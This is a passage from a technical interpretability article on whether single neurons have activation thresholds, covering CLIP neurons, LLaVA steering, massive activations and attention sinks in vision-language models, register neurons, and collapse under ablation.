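The neuron is strongly negative at that position, so setting it to zero already raises its activation a lot. All of these results could therefore lie on a smooth curve with a single peak. The rise is also tiny compared with the effect of another intervention in the same post, which changed many neurons and moved the gap between two cities by 5.7. The author chose to compare Austin with "the" after trying Sacramento, Dallas and Texas, which gave less coherent results. One prompt and one comparison chosen that way can't establish that a band exists, let alone that its edges are sharp.

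In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) found a broader version of the pattern when steering language models with single neurons. Small changes to a neuron's activation had no visible effect, moderate changes controlled the behaviour, and large changes made the output collapse.

A sudden change in the text can come from a gradual change in the logits, because the model switches words as soon as one logit overtakes another. Working out what the later layers can do to a steadily growing input helps in judging whether a real threshold is likely.

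### A later neuron that switches on

Suppose the dog neuron, with activation a, feeds a later ReLU neuron through a connection of strength w. The rest of the photograph contributes an amount c. The later neuron's pre-activation is then wa + c, and it switches on when the dog neuron reaches

a* = −c / w

In the earlier example, the "dog" score climbs only between activations of 6 and 6.4. The two later neurons could both have a w of 0.5, with a c of −3 for the first and −3.2 for the second. The score goes from 10% to 90% of its climb over 0.32 units of activation. Dividing by the dog neuron's standard deviation of 2 gives a width of 0.16, which is sharp.

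But c depends on what else is in the photograph. If another photograph adds 0.5 to both later neurons, the climb runs from 5 to 5.4 instead. If c varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the location of the climb varies with a standard deviation of 1. The average response then has a width of about 1.3, eight times the width in any single photograph. The output changes sharply in every photograph, but the dog neuron has no single threshold that applies to all of them.

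ReLU makes this example simpler than it would be in most transformers. CLIP's image transformer uses GELU, which curves upward over pre-activations from about −1.41 to 1.41. The dog neuron's activation has to change by 2.83/w to cross this range. If w is 0.5, that is 5.7 units, or almost three standard deviations. For the range to fit within a quarter of a standard deviation, w would have to be at least 5.7.

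If the dog neuron affects the output through thousands of later neurons that switch on at different activations of the dog neuron, the bends in their responses add up to a nearly smooth curve. The total changes sharply only if many of them switch at about the same activation or a few have a very large effect. Training could produce either, but nothing in the architecture makes either likely.

### Normalisation

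Transformers also rescale the residual stream before a block reads it. This step, called normalisation, brings the token's vector to a standard length, so later layers respond to its direction and not to how long it was. (The exact formula varies between models, and most also multiply each channel by a learned number.)

Suppose the stream has length R and a neuron adds an amount m at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(R² + m²). After rescaling to a length of 1, the part that lies in the neuron's direction is

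m / √(R² + m²)

This is also the cosine of the angle between the new stream and the neuron's direction. The stream's previous contents shrink to R / √(R² + m²) of their former share.

| Amount added (m) | Part in the neuron's direction | What remains of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1R | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5R | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| R | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2R | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 3R | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10R | 1.00 | 0.10 |

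Tripling the amount from R to 3R raises the cosine only from 0.71 to 0.95. The curve is steepest at the start and flattens steadily, so normalisation never produces a jump. Liu checked the formula in six model architectures and found it held to two decimal places, although a few neurons were already partly aligned with the stream before he raised their activations.

Normalisation can make a threshold more gradual. Raising the cosine from 0.10 to 0.15 takes an extra 0.05R, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes almost 1R, about 19 times as much. A later neuron that switches on over a fixed, narrow range of cosines would therefore look much less abrupt in a sweep if that range were near 1 than if it were near 0.

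Ordinary activations are probably on the straight part of the curve. If the stream has length 100 and the neuron's outgoing weight vector has length 0.5, an activation of 10 adds an m of 5, or 0.05R. The cosine is then within about 0.1% of a straight line through the start of the curve. Reaching 3R would take an activation of 600. With numbers like these, it isn't surprising that random neurons have straight responses, or that strange things happen when researchers push a neuron dozens of times further than usual.

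The last column of the table suggests why outputs become incoherent at high doses. At 3R, the rest of the stream, including the information the model has computed about the prompt, reaches the later layers at about a third of its normal strength.

Normalisation could even produce a band like the one in Gemma. Suppose "Austin" leads "the" by 2 logits, and the neuron's direction adds 0.7 to the lead for every R of push. With x = m/R, the lead after normalisation is

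(2 + 0.7x) / √(1 + x²)

The output rises from 2 to 2.12 at x = 0.35, returns to 2 by x = 0.8, and falls to 1.30 at x = 3. Lowering x to −1 reduces it to 0.92. Small increases in x therefore raise the output slightly, while larger increases and any decrease lower it, even though the formula is smooth and contains no threshold.

This doesn't prove that normalisation caused the result in the forum post. The post's author attributes the result to saturation and later interactions, without separating the two. Gemma-2 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Liu notes that this limits how much a single neuron can change the stream. In such a model, a very large activation mostly reduces the contribution of the other neurons in the same layer.

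### What CLIP's neurons do to its answers

None of the main vision studies densely sweeps a single neuron's activation. They either ablate neurons or try a handful of strengths, so they can show that a neuron or unit matters, but not the shape of the output's response to its activation.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* found that each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of images, but its measure of this effect can't reveal a threshold in the output response. The measure multiplies the neuron's activation on each image token by a fixed vector and by the attention that later heads give the token, then adds up the results. Attention is held fixed at its values for the unedited image, so doubling a neuron's activations exactly doubles its measured effect. Significant effects are rare because high activations are rare, or because the later heads seldom attend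 to the tokens where they occur.

In the supporting ablation experiment, the researchers replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages. Accuracy changed little when they did this only for the images where each neuron's effect was small, but dropped significantly when they did it for the 100 images where each neuron's effect was largest. Like any ablation, this did not test values between the original and the replacement.

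The researchers also found that a neuron's effects on different images had roughly the same direction in CLIP's shared space for pictures and text, scaled by an amount that depended on the image. When they replaced the effects with this approximation, accuracy hardly changed. The shared direction bears more directly on thresholds, because a neuron that pushed the answer towards foxes at low activations and towards dogs at high ones would need two directions. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, but a single direction strengthens both together instead of switching between them.

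This is evidence against switches of that kind in CLIP, with two reservations. In one late layer, the main direction accounted for only 48% of the variation in the effects. The researchers also estimated the main direction from the images with the largest effects, so it may describe weak activations less well.

A real sweep would also include how later layers react. When the researchers replaced activations in the same layer with their averages and let the rest of the network respond, CLIP classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they removed only the effects that flow through later attention heads, it classified 29.6% correctly. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for what is missing. Self-repair could flatten a neuron's output response. It could also create a threshold if it worked up to some level of disturbance and then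 failed, but an ablation can't show whether this happens.

### Steering LLaVA with single units

Researchers have changed the strength of single sparse autoencoder units in LLaVA. Changing one unit moves an image token along a direction that usually involves many channels, so the results are only indirect evidence about neurons.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a late layer of CLIP's image encoder. They inserted it between the encoder and LLaVA's language model, which they left unchanged, and fixed one unit at a chosen value for every image token.

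In one example, researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. With little steering, the poem mentioned the colour white. As they raised the activation of a unit associated with pencils, the poem began to include a pencil's attributes, then pencils themselves, and finally only pencils. In another example, they pushed the activations of units for knives and laptops to increasingly negative values. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and the laptop as a computer monitor, then left them out, but still mentioned the strawberries and the pencil holder.

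These intermediate stages suggest a gradual change, but the evidence is weak because each example covers only a few strengths, and a logit could jump between two of them. The negative values are also unnatural, since units of this kind normally output zero or a positive number.

Pach and colleagues tested 100 units more systematically, using another language model to judge the answers. When they tried to insert a concept, it appeared in 48.7% of the answers, and 42.4% of the answers both included it and followed the original prompt. When they tried to suppress a concept, it disappeared from 64.4% of the descriptions. These rates don't measure how the effect grows with steering strength.

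In a separate test, Pach and colleagues set units to 100, one at a time, and asked LLaVA to describe a white image in exactly one word. They scored how well the word matched the pictures that normally activate the unit most. The average score rose from 0.212 to 0.259, on a scale where random pairs of ImageNet pictures and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283. The effect is clear, but two points on the curve are not enough to tell a straight line from a step.

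Pach and colleagues also found that a unit for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and that some units that detect a concept have no clear steering effect. Evidently, the images that activate a unit don't reliably predict its effect on the output, even when the unit responds to a single concept.

Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, corrected LLaVA's mistakes by changing the activations of single units. LLaVA wrongly said there was a dog in a photograph of a partly hidden sheep. Setting a dog unit to −10 changed the answer to "no". For another picture, suppressing a strawberry unit changed LLaVA's description of a black apple from "red" to "black". Both examples compare only the outputs before and after the change, and a yes-or-no answer would flip suddenly even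 if the logits changed steadily.

They did vary the strength when steering many units at once. For each image, they calculated the difference in the units' activations between the clean image and a noisy copy, then added a multiple of that difference to the clean activations. A multiple of 0.1 had little effect, 1 gave the best overall results, and much larger values made them worse. Performance again peaked at an intermediate strength, but because many units changed together, these results can't be used to locate a threshold in any one of them.

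Lyu and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to a photograph of a camera. As the activation of a camera unit gradually fell, LLaVA's description changed from "black Konica Minolta camera with a large lens" to "camera with a large lens", and then omitted the camera. The unit's activation changed in response to the image instead of being set by hand, but the noise changed many other units too, so the omission can't be attributed to this one.

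## Sudden massive activations in vision-language models

When the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B processed one photograph, the image token for a patch of sky had ordinary values through the first sixteen layers. The next layer raised one of its channels to about 7,000, while the token's typical value was 4.6. Such massive activations, or spikes, appear only on a few fixed channels of the residual stream and are thousands of times the typical size.

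The activation jumps from one layer to the next, so a plot of the jump has depth on its horizontal axis. None of the three curves defined at the start has that axis, and a value can jump between layers without depending abruptly on anything. To find out whether there is a threshold, we need to know what makes the layer add such a large number.

### Spikes on text

Language models produce massive activations even without images. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them in the Llama and Qwen families, where they appear on the first token and sometimes on punctuation such as full stops. An early MLP adds huge values to the spike channels. These values stay in the residual stream until one of the last layers roughly cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

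A spike channel is not a neuron, but neurons produce the spike. The amount an MLP adds to channel d (its "write") is a sum over all its hidden neurons:

write on channel d = Σᵢ W_dᵢ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and W_dᵢ is the outgoing weight from that neuron to the channel. Sun and colleagues found unusually large outgoing weights for certain neurons. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes columns of outgoing weights that already have the shape of a massive activation. A small group of neurons therefore probably contributes most of what is added to the channel.

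Tokens with spikes are often attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention while adding little to the output. Sun and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which shrinks every channel of such a token except the spike channels. These tokens therefore enter the next attention block nearly identical, and attention heads can learn to send spare attention to them.

Massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately, though. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest activation in the standard design was 3,818, and its sink score, which measures how common sinks are, was 46.0%. Normalising each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520 but only lowered the sink score to 44.7%.

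### Ten models that spike and fifteen that don't

In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) looked for spikes on image tokens in 25 open vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attaches an image encoder to a language model that already spikes on text, so they knew which channels to watch. They gave every model 300 photographs of everyday scenes, each followed by a short question, and recorded the image tokens' activations after every layer.

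For each token they calculated

Ψ = (largest absolute value on the spike channels) / (median absolute value over all tokens and channels in that layer)

An image counted as spiking if some image token in the deeper 60% of layers had a Ψ of at least 1,000 and a value of at least 100. Tokens that already had a value of 100 or more when they arrived from the image encoder didn't count, since the language model hadn't produced those values.

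Fifteen models spiked on none of the images. The table shows the other ten, with layers counted from 0.

| Model | Images with a spike | Largest Ψ | Layer of text spike | Layer of visual spike | Typical write on the image token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1.7% | 13,487 | 6 | 43 | 8,423 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.7% | 21,292 | 6 | 16 | 6,092 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 16.3% | 18,579 | 6 | 16 | 5,786 |
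| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.7% | 22,665 | 6 | 43 | 15,631 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 5,278 | 6 | 38 | 3,919 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.7% | 32,050 | 6 | 16 | 12,275 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 69.0% | 22,403 | 6 | 19 | 10,494 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.3% | 23,579 | 6 | 16 | 6,736 |
| Pixtral-12B | 99.7% | 23,130 | 2 | 2 | 2,518 |
| Molmo2-8B | 100.0% | 27,449 | 6 | 16 | 13,544 |

In each of these models, one layer raises the value of an image token's spike channel from the tens or below into the thousands, where it stays until the final layers. Ngnawé and colleagues call this layer the visual switch. In every model except Pixtral-12B, this switch comes well after the layer that writes the text spike.

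No image in the fifteen non-spiking models had a Ψ above 877, while the highest Ψ in every spiking model was at least 5,278. These figures compare only each model's most extreme image. Individual images came much closer to the cut-off of 1,000. Across all 7,500, none had a Ψ between 970 and 1,186, but some fell at either end of that range.

The ten models also provide fewer than ten independent cases, because nine of them use Qwen language models. Models with the same language model share a visual switch, but images trigger it at very different rates. The three models that use Qwen3-8B spike on 13%, 62% and 100% of images.

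Ngnawé and colleagues tried to predict from the text-only language model whether a vision-language model would spike. One rule used how late the text spike appears, and the other used how much a middle layer could write. They set both rules using 13 language models, then tested them on two new models. Both rules were right about one model and wrong about the other, so it remains unclear why some models spike and others don't.

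### The measuring rule decides the answer

*See What You Are Told* (2025), an earlier study of LLaVA and similar models, used a different rule. It divides the value on the spike channels by the root mean square (RMS) of the same token:

φ = (largest absolute value on the spike channels) / RMS(token)

A token passes if φ is at least 20. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) uses the same cut-off.

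Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, all with the value 1 except the spike channel, which has 25. The RMS is about 1.07, so φ is about 23 and the token passes. If the median for the whole layer is also 1, Ψ is only 25, far below 1,000. Now raise the spike channel to 10,000. Ψ rises to 10,000, but φ rises only to 64, because the spike also increases the RMS in the denominator. In general, φ can't exceed the square root of the number of channels. φ measures how concentrated a token is, and it barely distinguishes a moderately raised channel from a massive one.

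When Ngnawé and colleagues applied both rules to the same images, φ marked 83 to 100% of image tokens in 21 of the 25 models, while Ψ marked at most 1% in any model. By φ, 23 models spike on every image, but in most of them the spike channel is only somewhat raised on all image tokens. Raising the cut-off for φ doesn't fix this, because a typical spike token in Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 47.0, while tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which never spikes, score up to 86.1.

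The choice of rule also explains an apparent contradiction about LLaVA-1.5-7B. *See What You Are Told* reports that massive activations emerge on its image tokens in layer 2, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues classify it as non-spiking. It peaks at a Ψ between 500 and 1,000 on 294 of the 300 images, so a cut-off of 500 would have made it one of the most reliable spikers in the study. There is still a reason to treat it differently. Its top image token is typically only 1.1 times as high as the runner-up. In nine of the ten spiking models, the top token is typically 18 to 378 times as high. (Molmo2-8B is the exception, with a median of seven spike tokens per image.)

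Attention provides a partly independent check on Ψ. Ngnawé and colleagues counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the attention that went to image tokens in at least one deep layer. Across nine of the ten spiking models combined, a sink formed in about 97% of the runs with a spike and under 1% of the runs without one. In Molmo2-8B, a sink formed in only 24 to 34% of runs, even though the model spiked in all of them, and a few non-spiking models sometimes formed sinks too. The check mostly supports Ψ, but sinks can't be used as a proxy for spikes.

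Ψ has its own weakness because it depends on how small the typical value is. In Pixtral-12B, a channel value of about 2,500 gives a Ψ of about 32,000 just after the switch. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the typical write is larger, at 3,919, but Ψ never exceeds 5,278.

### What triggers the write

The MLP in the visual switch adds a large value only if its input points roughly in one particular direction. Ngnawé and colleagues define this trigger direction t as the unit vector that produces the largest write:

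t = argmax over ‖u‖ = 1 of s_d w_d · h(u)

Here u is a possible direction for the MLP's input, h(u) is the list of the hidden neurons' activations for that input, and w_d contains the neurons' outgoing weights to spike channel d. The sign s_d is +1 for a positive spike and −1 for a negative one. The researchers found t by starting from several directions and repeatedly adjusting each one to increase the write. The search used the weights and the sign, but no images.

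Sun and colleagues had already derived an approximation that shows how the write grows. In the neurons that write the spike, both of SwiGLU's weighted sums use nearly the same incoming weights, up to scale. An input that is twice as aligned with those weights therefore doubles both sums and roughly quadruples the activation. Because normalisation fixes the input's length, only its direction matters:

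write ≈ λD cos²θ

Here D is the number of channels, λ is a constant that depends on the weights, and θ is the angle between the input and the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues call this a directional quadratic amplifier. Its best direction almost exactly matches the t that Ngnawé and colleagues found, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999.

An alignment (cosine) of 0.05 gives 0.0025 of the maximum write, and an alignment of 0.30 gives 0.09, which is 36 times as much. For the visual switch of Qwen3-4B, where an input fully aligned with t would produce a write of 37,895, the formula gives these values:

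| Alignment with t | Write on the spike channel |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 379 |
| 0.20 | 1,516 |
| 0.30 | 3,411 |
| 0.40 | 6,063 |

The published figures allow a rough test of the formula. The next table compares the write that Ngnawé and colleagues measured with the predicted write, which is the maximum write times the square of the spike token's typical alignment just before the MLP. The alignments come from only 5 to 49 spiking images per model, and the measured writes come from a different set of images.

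| Model | Alignment | Maximum write | Predicted write | Measured write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40 | 37,895 | 6,063 | 6,736 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.42 | 37,895 | 6,685 | 5,786 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.28 | 79,635 | 6,243 | 6,092 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.43 | 79,635 | 14,725 | 12,275 |

The predictions are all within about 20% of the measured values, so the quadratic formula describes the size of the spikes fairly well.

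The formula is less accurate for weakly aligned or opposed inputs. It gives the same write for t and for the opposite direction, because squaring removes the sign. In the real MLP, one of the two directions produces almost nothing, because SwiGLU suppresses negative gates. SwiGLU also reduces small positive gates, so the true ratio between the writes at alignments of 0.30 and 0.05 can be higher than the formula's 36. For a neuron whose two weighted sums are exactly equal, the ratio is at most about 55.

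### A threshold or a steep amplifier?

The quadratic formula has no threshold. Its curve is a parabola, like that of the toy network that squares its input, so the write rises over most of any sweep that starts from zero alignment. The curve doesn't change abruptly when Ψ reaches 1,000, a level the researchers chose.

The layer looks like a switch because very few tokens have intermediate alignments. At the input to the visual switch, the typical spike token has an alignment between 0.08 and 0.62 in nine of the models, and 0.06 in InternVL3.5-38B, which spiked on only five images. In every model except Molmo2-8B, 99% of the other tokens have alignments below 0.05. A smooth curve therefore produces very large writes for the spike tokens and very small ones for the rest, much as a gradual neuron can still separate whole dogs from foxes.

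The gap between the groups must come from earlier layers, where the change may well be abrupt. In eight of the ten models, the eventual spike token has almost no alignment with t until one or two layers before the switch. In Qwen3-VL-4B, its median alignment is −0.01 four layers before the switch, 0.01 one layer before, and 0.27 at the switch.

An accidental test showed that those earlier layers are sensitive enough for tiny numerical differences to determine whether a run spikes. Ngnawé and colleagues ran the same 200 questions with two standard attention programs whose numerical results differ slightly. In the eight models that spike on some images but not others, between 2 and 35 of the 200 runs spiked under one program and not the other. In the Qwen3-VL-4B runs that changed, the best-aligned image token had a median alignment of 0.38 with the program that produced a spike and 0.04 with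 the other. By the quadratic formula, that is a 90-fold difference in the write.

These runs were selected because they changed, so they show the most sensitive cases. They still suggest that the abruptness comes mainly from how alignment depends on the image. One could test this directly by blending an image that causes no spike into a slightly altered copy that causes one, over a few hundred steps, and recording the alignment and the write at each step. A second sweep could hold the image fixed and scale the trigger component of the MLP's input from zero to its full size, to measure the amplifier's own response curve on real tokens.

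The closest experiment to a sweep concerns text spikes. Ngnawé and colleagues gave the language model inside Qwen3-VL-4B a single random vector as its first token and varied the vector's length.

| Length of the random vector | Share that spike | Spike channel after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (same as a word) | 100% | 7,904 |
| 11.1 | 99.0% | 7,200 |
| 22.1 | 14.0% | 150 |
| 44.2 | 0.1% | 30 |

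The value on the spike channel falls by a factor of 48 when the length of the vector at the first position doubles from 11.1 to 22.1. The early layers add a total of 20 to 34 units of length to the first token, mostly along the trigger direction for text. A short vector therefore ends up pointing in that direction regardless of its original direction, while a long one keeps its own. The input response is steep, but the table has only two lengths on either side of the drop, so it can't show how narrow the drop is. The experiment also varies a whole vector, so it doesn't measure a single neuron.

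Neither sudden massive activations nor attention sinks require SwiGLU. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with GELU, the largest activation was 3,369, close to the 3,818 with SwiGLU, and it still grew mostly in one step. With purely linear MLPs, it was 688 and built up over several layers. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), sinks appeared with all six activation functions tested, including plain ReLU.

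### Which image token spikes

The visual spike depends on the earlier text spike. In eight of the nine models where the visual switch comes later, the image token that will spike typically gives the text token 51 to 79% of its attention once the text spike has appeared. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked that attention, the visual spike disappeared on 75 to 100% of images in those eight models. The image token attended to other image tokens instead, which added much more to its vector and pushed it away from the trigger direction. The text token seems to protect the image token by acting as an attention sink, since attending to it adds little to the image token's vector.

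The photograph also affects which token spikes. For each image token, the researchers took the average of all the other image tokens and measured how far the token extends in the direction of that average. They call this the token's shared part. On 43 to 97% of images with a spike, the spike token was among the 10% of image tokens with the smallest shared part, compared with 10% of images expected by chance. Tokens with a small shared part often lie in the background, but most background tokens never spike.

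They also moved spikes deliberately. In one test, they scaled all the tokens in one quarter of the image to a tenth of their length before the language model received them. In six of the models, this raised the share of spiking images whose spike landed in that quarter from 9–19% to 33–79%. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Pixtral-12B, scaling didn't attract the spike.

The switch seems to exist before the model is trained on images, and that training changes the values that reach it. Ten layers of the text-only Qwen3-4B, including layer 16, could write more than 5,000 on its spike channel. When Ngnawé and colleagues gave this model the image tokens that Qwen3-VL-4B's language model receives, it didn't spike on any image. When they instead gave it Qwen3-VL-4B's values at the input to layer 16, it spiked on the same token in 90% of the images on which Qwen3-VL-4B did.

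### Changing the image or removing the trigger

Small changes to a photograph can create, remove or move a spike. Ngnawé and colleagues tested each of the ten spiking models on 200 questions after damaging the images in six ways, including noise, blur and heavy JPEG compression. Damage created a spike 3,152 times and removed one 476 times. Gains and losses can nearly cancel out in the overall rate. In Qwen3-VL-32B, brightening the images lowered the share of questions with a spike only from 41% to 39%, but 39 questions gained a spike and 43 lost one.

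They also designed an attack that uses a model's weights to find the most effective pixel changes. Changing each colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, was enough to create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models. In one example, the attack raised Ψ from 204 to 19,628, and the model still answered "cheese". Across all models and attack strengths, 93 to 100% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same.

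This sensitivity doesn't show that an output has a threshold, because the model's answer usually stays the same even when the spike changes enormously. The attack also stops as soon as Ψ crosses the cut-off, so it doesn't trace the curve on either side of the cut-off.

To prevent spikes, the researchers removed the trigger component from the input x of the switch's MLP, for every image token:

x′ = x − (t · x)t

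Removing the trigger component eliminated spikes on undamaged images in six of the ten models and reduced their frequency by 45 to 81% in the other four. Removing a random direction did not change the spike rate, which is good evidence that the trigger component causes the write. However, the experiment tested the component only as present or absent.

Removing the trigger component changed only one of 1,600 yes-or-no answers in eight models. The other two models were more sensitive when they wrote captions. Molmo2-8B kept 53% of its captions word for word and Pixtral-12B kept 13%, compared with 88% and 63% when a random direction was removed instead. Pixtral-12B's captions scored somewhat better after the trigger component was removed, so a change in wording doesn't necessarily mean that the spike was useful. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open what purpose, if any, visual spikes serve.

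### Register neurons in vision transformers

A related phenomenon occurs in image encoders, where researchers have traced it to individual neurons. Some patches in a vision transformer develop vectors with an unusually large norm, or length, often in uninformative areas such as plain backgrounds. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) added a few blank tokens, called registers, during training, and the outliers then appeared only in the registers.

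In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) ran OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to look for the origin of these outliers. They found that the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, and that fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active on the outlier patches. To find such neurons automatically, they marked every patch whose norm exceeded 75, averaged each neuron's activation over those patches, and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages, which they call register neurons.

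They tested the neurons by moving the outliers. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a chosen patch, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to that patch, and so did the attention it attracted. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons in the same way had little effect. The outliers also seem important to the network's performance, because setting the register neurons to zero everywhere cut ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

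Moving outliers can make CLIP less likely to misclassify an object that has a misleading word written on it. In one test, such words caused misclassifications on 50.5% of images. Moving the outliers onto the writing, which changed about 0.02% of the neurons, reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, the researchers found 100 register neurons among about 100,000 in the image encoder and moved the outliers into an extra token. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

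Jiang and colleagues changed the neurons directly and the outliers changed as a result, which is much stronger evidence about neurons than the work on spikes. But they tested only two settings, zero and the neuron's highest activation, so their results aren't evidence of a threshold. Each neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so the patch's norm just after layer 6 should rise smoothly between the two settings. Later layers could still respond abruptly to that rise. Sweeping all ten neurons together, and recording the norm and the attention at each step, would show whether they respond that way.

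The cut-off of 75 is also a choice. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. Under that definition, every model has outliers, even if the distribution of its norms is smooth and has a single peak.

It is not yet clear how much the encoder's outliers affect the language model. Jiang and colleagues found that, in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, the outliers draw the language model's attention to the wrong parts of the picture. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that language models largely ignore the outlier tokens and form their own visual sinks from other image tokens.

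## Abrupt changes that are not a neuron's threshold

Visual spikes appear from one layer to the next, without anyone raising a neuron's activation. Three other abrupt changes are just as easy to mistake for a neuron's threshold. A model can collapse when researchers remove one neuron too many. Its output can change suddenly while they move its whole internal state from the state produced by one input to the state produced by another. Its answer can also flip while the scores that determine it change steadily.

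### Collapse after a few removals

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) counted how many units they could mask (normally, set to zero) in a vision-language model before it stopped producing meaningful text. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. Both use a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, but InstructBLIP passes image information to it through a small transformer called the Q-Former.

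Their method, Consistently Activated Neurons (CAN), first ranks the units. They showed each model 300 photographs from each of ten categories, such as dogs and sofas, and asked it to describe the object. A unit's score is

importance = average over images of |∂L/∂a|^α · |a|

where a is the unit's activation and ∂L/∂a is the slope of the loss L with respect to it. For InstructBLIP they set α to 1, so the score estimates how much the loss would change without the unit if the response were a straight line. For LLaVA they set α to 0, which leaves only the average size of the activation.

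They then masked the highest-ranked units, adding one unit to the masked set at a time in LLaVA's language model and 100 at a time in InstructBLIP's. At each stage they measured perplexity on the original model's answers and the CLIP score, CLIP's rating of how well a description matches its picture. They counted a collapse when perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step and the CLIP score was 22 or lower, about the score for a randomly paired description and picture.

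The table gives the range over the ten categories. For the vision parts, failure means only that the CLIP score fell to about 22.

| Part of the model | Units masked at failure | Share of that part | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, language-model gates | 5 | 0.001% | 2,218–4,904 |
| LLaVA, MLP output channels | 4 | 0.003% | 3,612–8,151 |
| LLaVA, link from encoder to language model | 2,500–4,000 | 61–97% | 1–5 |
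| LLaVA, image encoder | 17,500–30,000 | 17–30% | 1–4 |
| InstructBLIP, language-model gates | 1,200–10,600 | 0.3–3% | 31–152 |
| InstructBLIP, MLP output channels | 1,000–14,400 | 0.8–11% | 518–4,615 |
| InstructBLIP, Q-Former | 30–150 | 0.3–1.6% | 2–3 |
| InstructBLIP, image encoder | 20,000–62,500 | 8–26% | 2 |

Damage to the vision parts left both models fluent but wrong about the picture. Only damage to the language model stopped them from writing sensibly, and it did so even when the input contained no image.

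Masking a gate sets the neuron's activation to zero, so masking five gates is an ordinary ablation of five neurons. The widely quoted figure of four refers to channels of the MLP's output, each of which sums contributions from all 11,008 neurons in its layer.

The same five gates caused the collapse in every category, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32 (counting from 0). The four output channels are split evenly between the same two layers. This pattern looks a lot like the massive activations that language models produce on text, which an early MLP writes and one of the last layers cancels. Ranking LLaVA's units by size alone would select those values, whether or not all of them matter. Lu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but other work gives it some support. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the four largest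 residual-stream values at the input to each full attention layer lowered average accuracy in all six models tested.

Lu and colleagues describe two stages in the collapse. On photographs of cars, masking LLaVA's first four gates lowered the CLIP score from 31 to 21, and the answers already contained unintelligible tokens. Perplexity barely changed until the fifth gate was also masked, then rose sharply. They suggest that errors build up as the model processes its own output, until it can no longer correct them.

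The jump is real, but it is plotted against the number of masked neurons, not the activation of any one neuron. Masking the fifth neuron is an ablation, which can't show whether that neuron's effect has a threshold or changes linearly with its activation. In InstructBLIP, each step masks another 100 units, so we also don't know which neuron is responsible.

To look for a threshold in LLaVA, one could keep the first four neurons masked and sweep the fifth from its normal value to zero, separately for each photograph. Masking the fifth neuron alone would also show whether the collapse needs the other four. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their set may not be the smallest possible.

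Such a sweep should record the logarithm of perplexity. On dog photographs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 8,820. If its logarithm had risen at a constant rate, perplexity would have been only about 139 halfway through the sweep, less than 2% of the way up. On a linear scale, the model would then appear to collapse suddenly near the end.

The replacement value matters too. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect, but most neurons probably have activations much closer to zero than the top-ranked ones, so setting them to zero changes them less. Replacing the five activations with their averages would be a useful check. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post about a language model, describes an apparently clean link between an attention head and a sparse autoencoder unit that depended on the choice between these two replacements.

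### Plateaus in a model's internal state

Other experiments gradually change a language model's whole internal state instead of removing parts of it. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at one token in random directions, keeping its length the same. The model's predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector instead of a real one, the predictions changed immediately. They called the range where predictions hardly changed an activation plateau, and warned that it might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unnatural inputs.

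Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real states. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the last token's residual stream after the first layer, giving vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with that vector replaced by

A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final state had moved.

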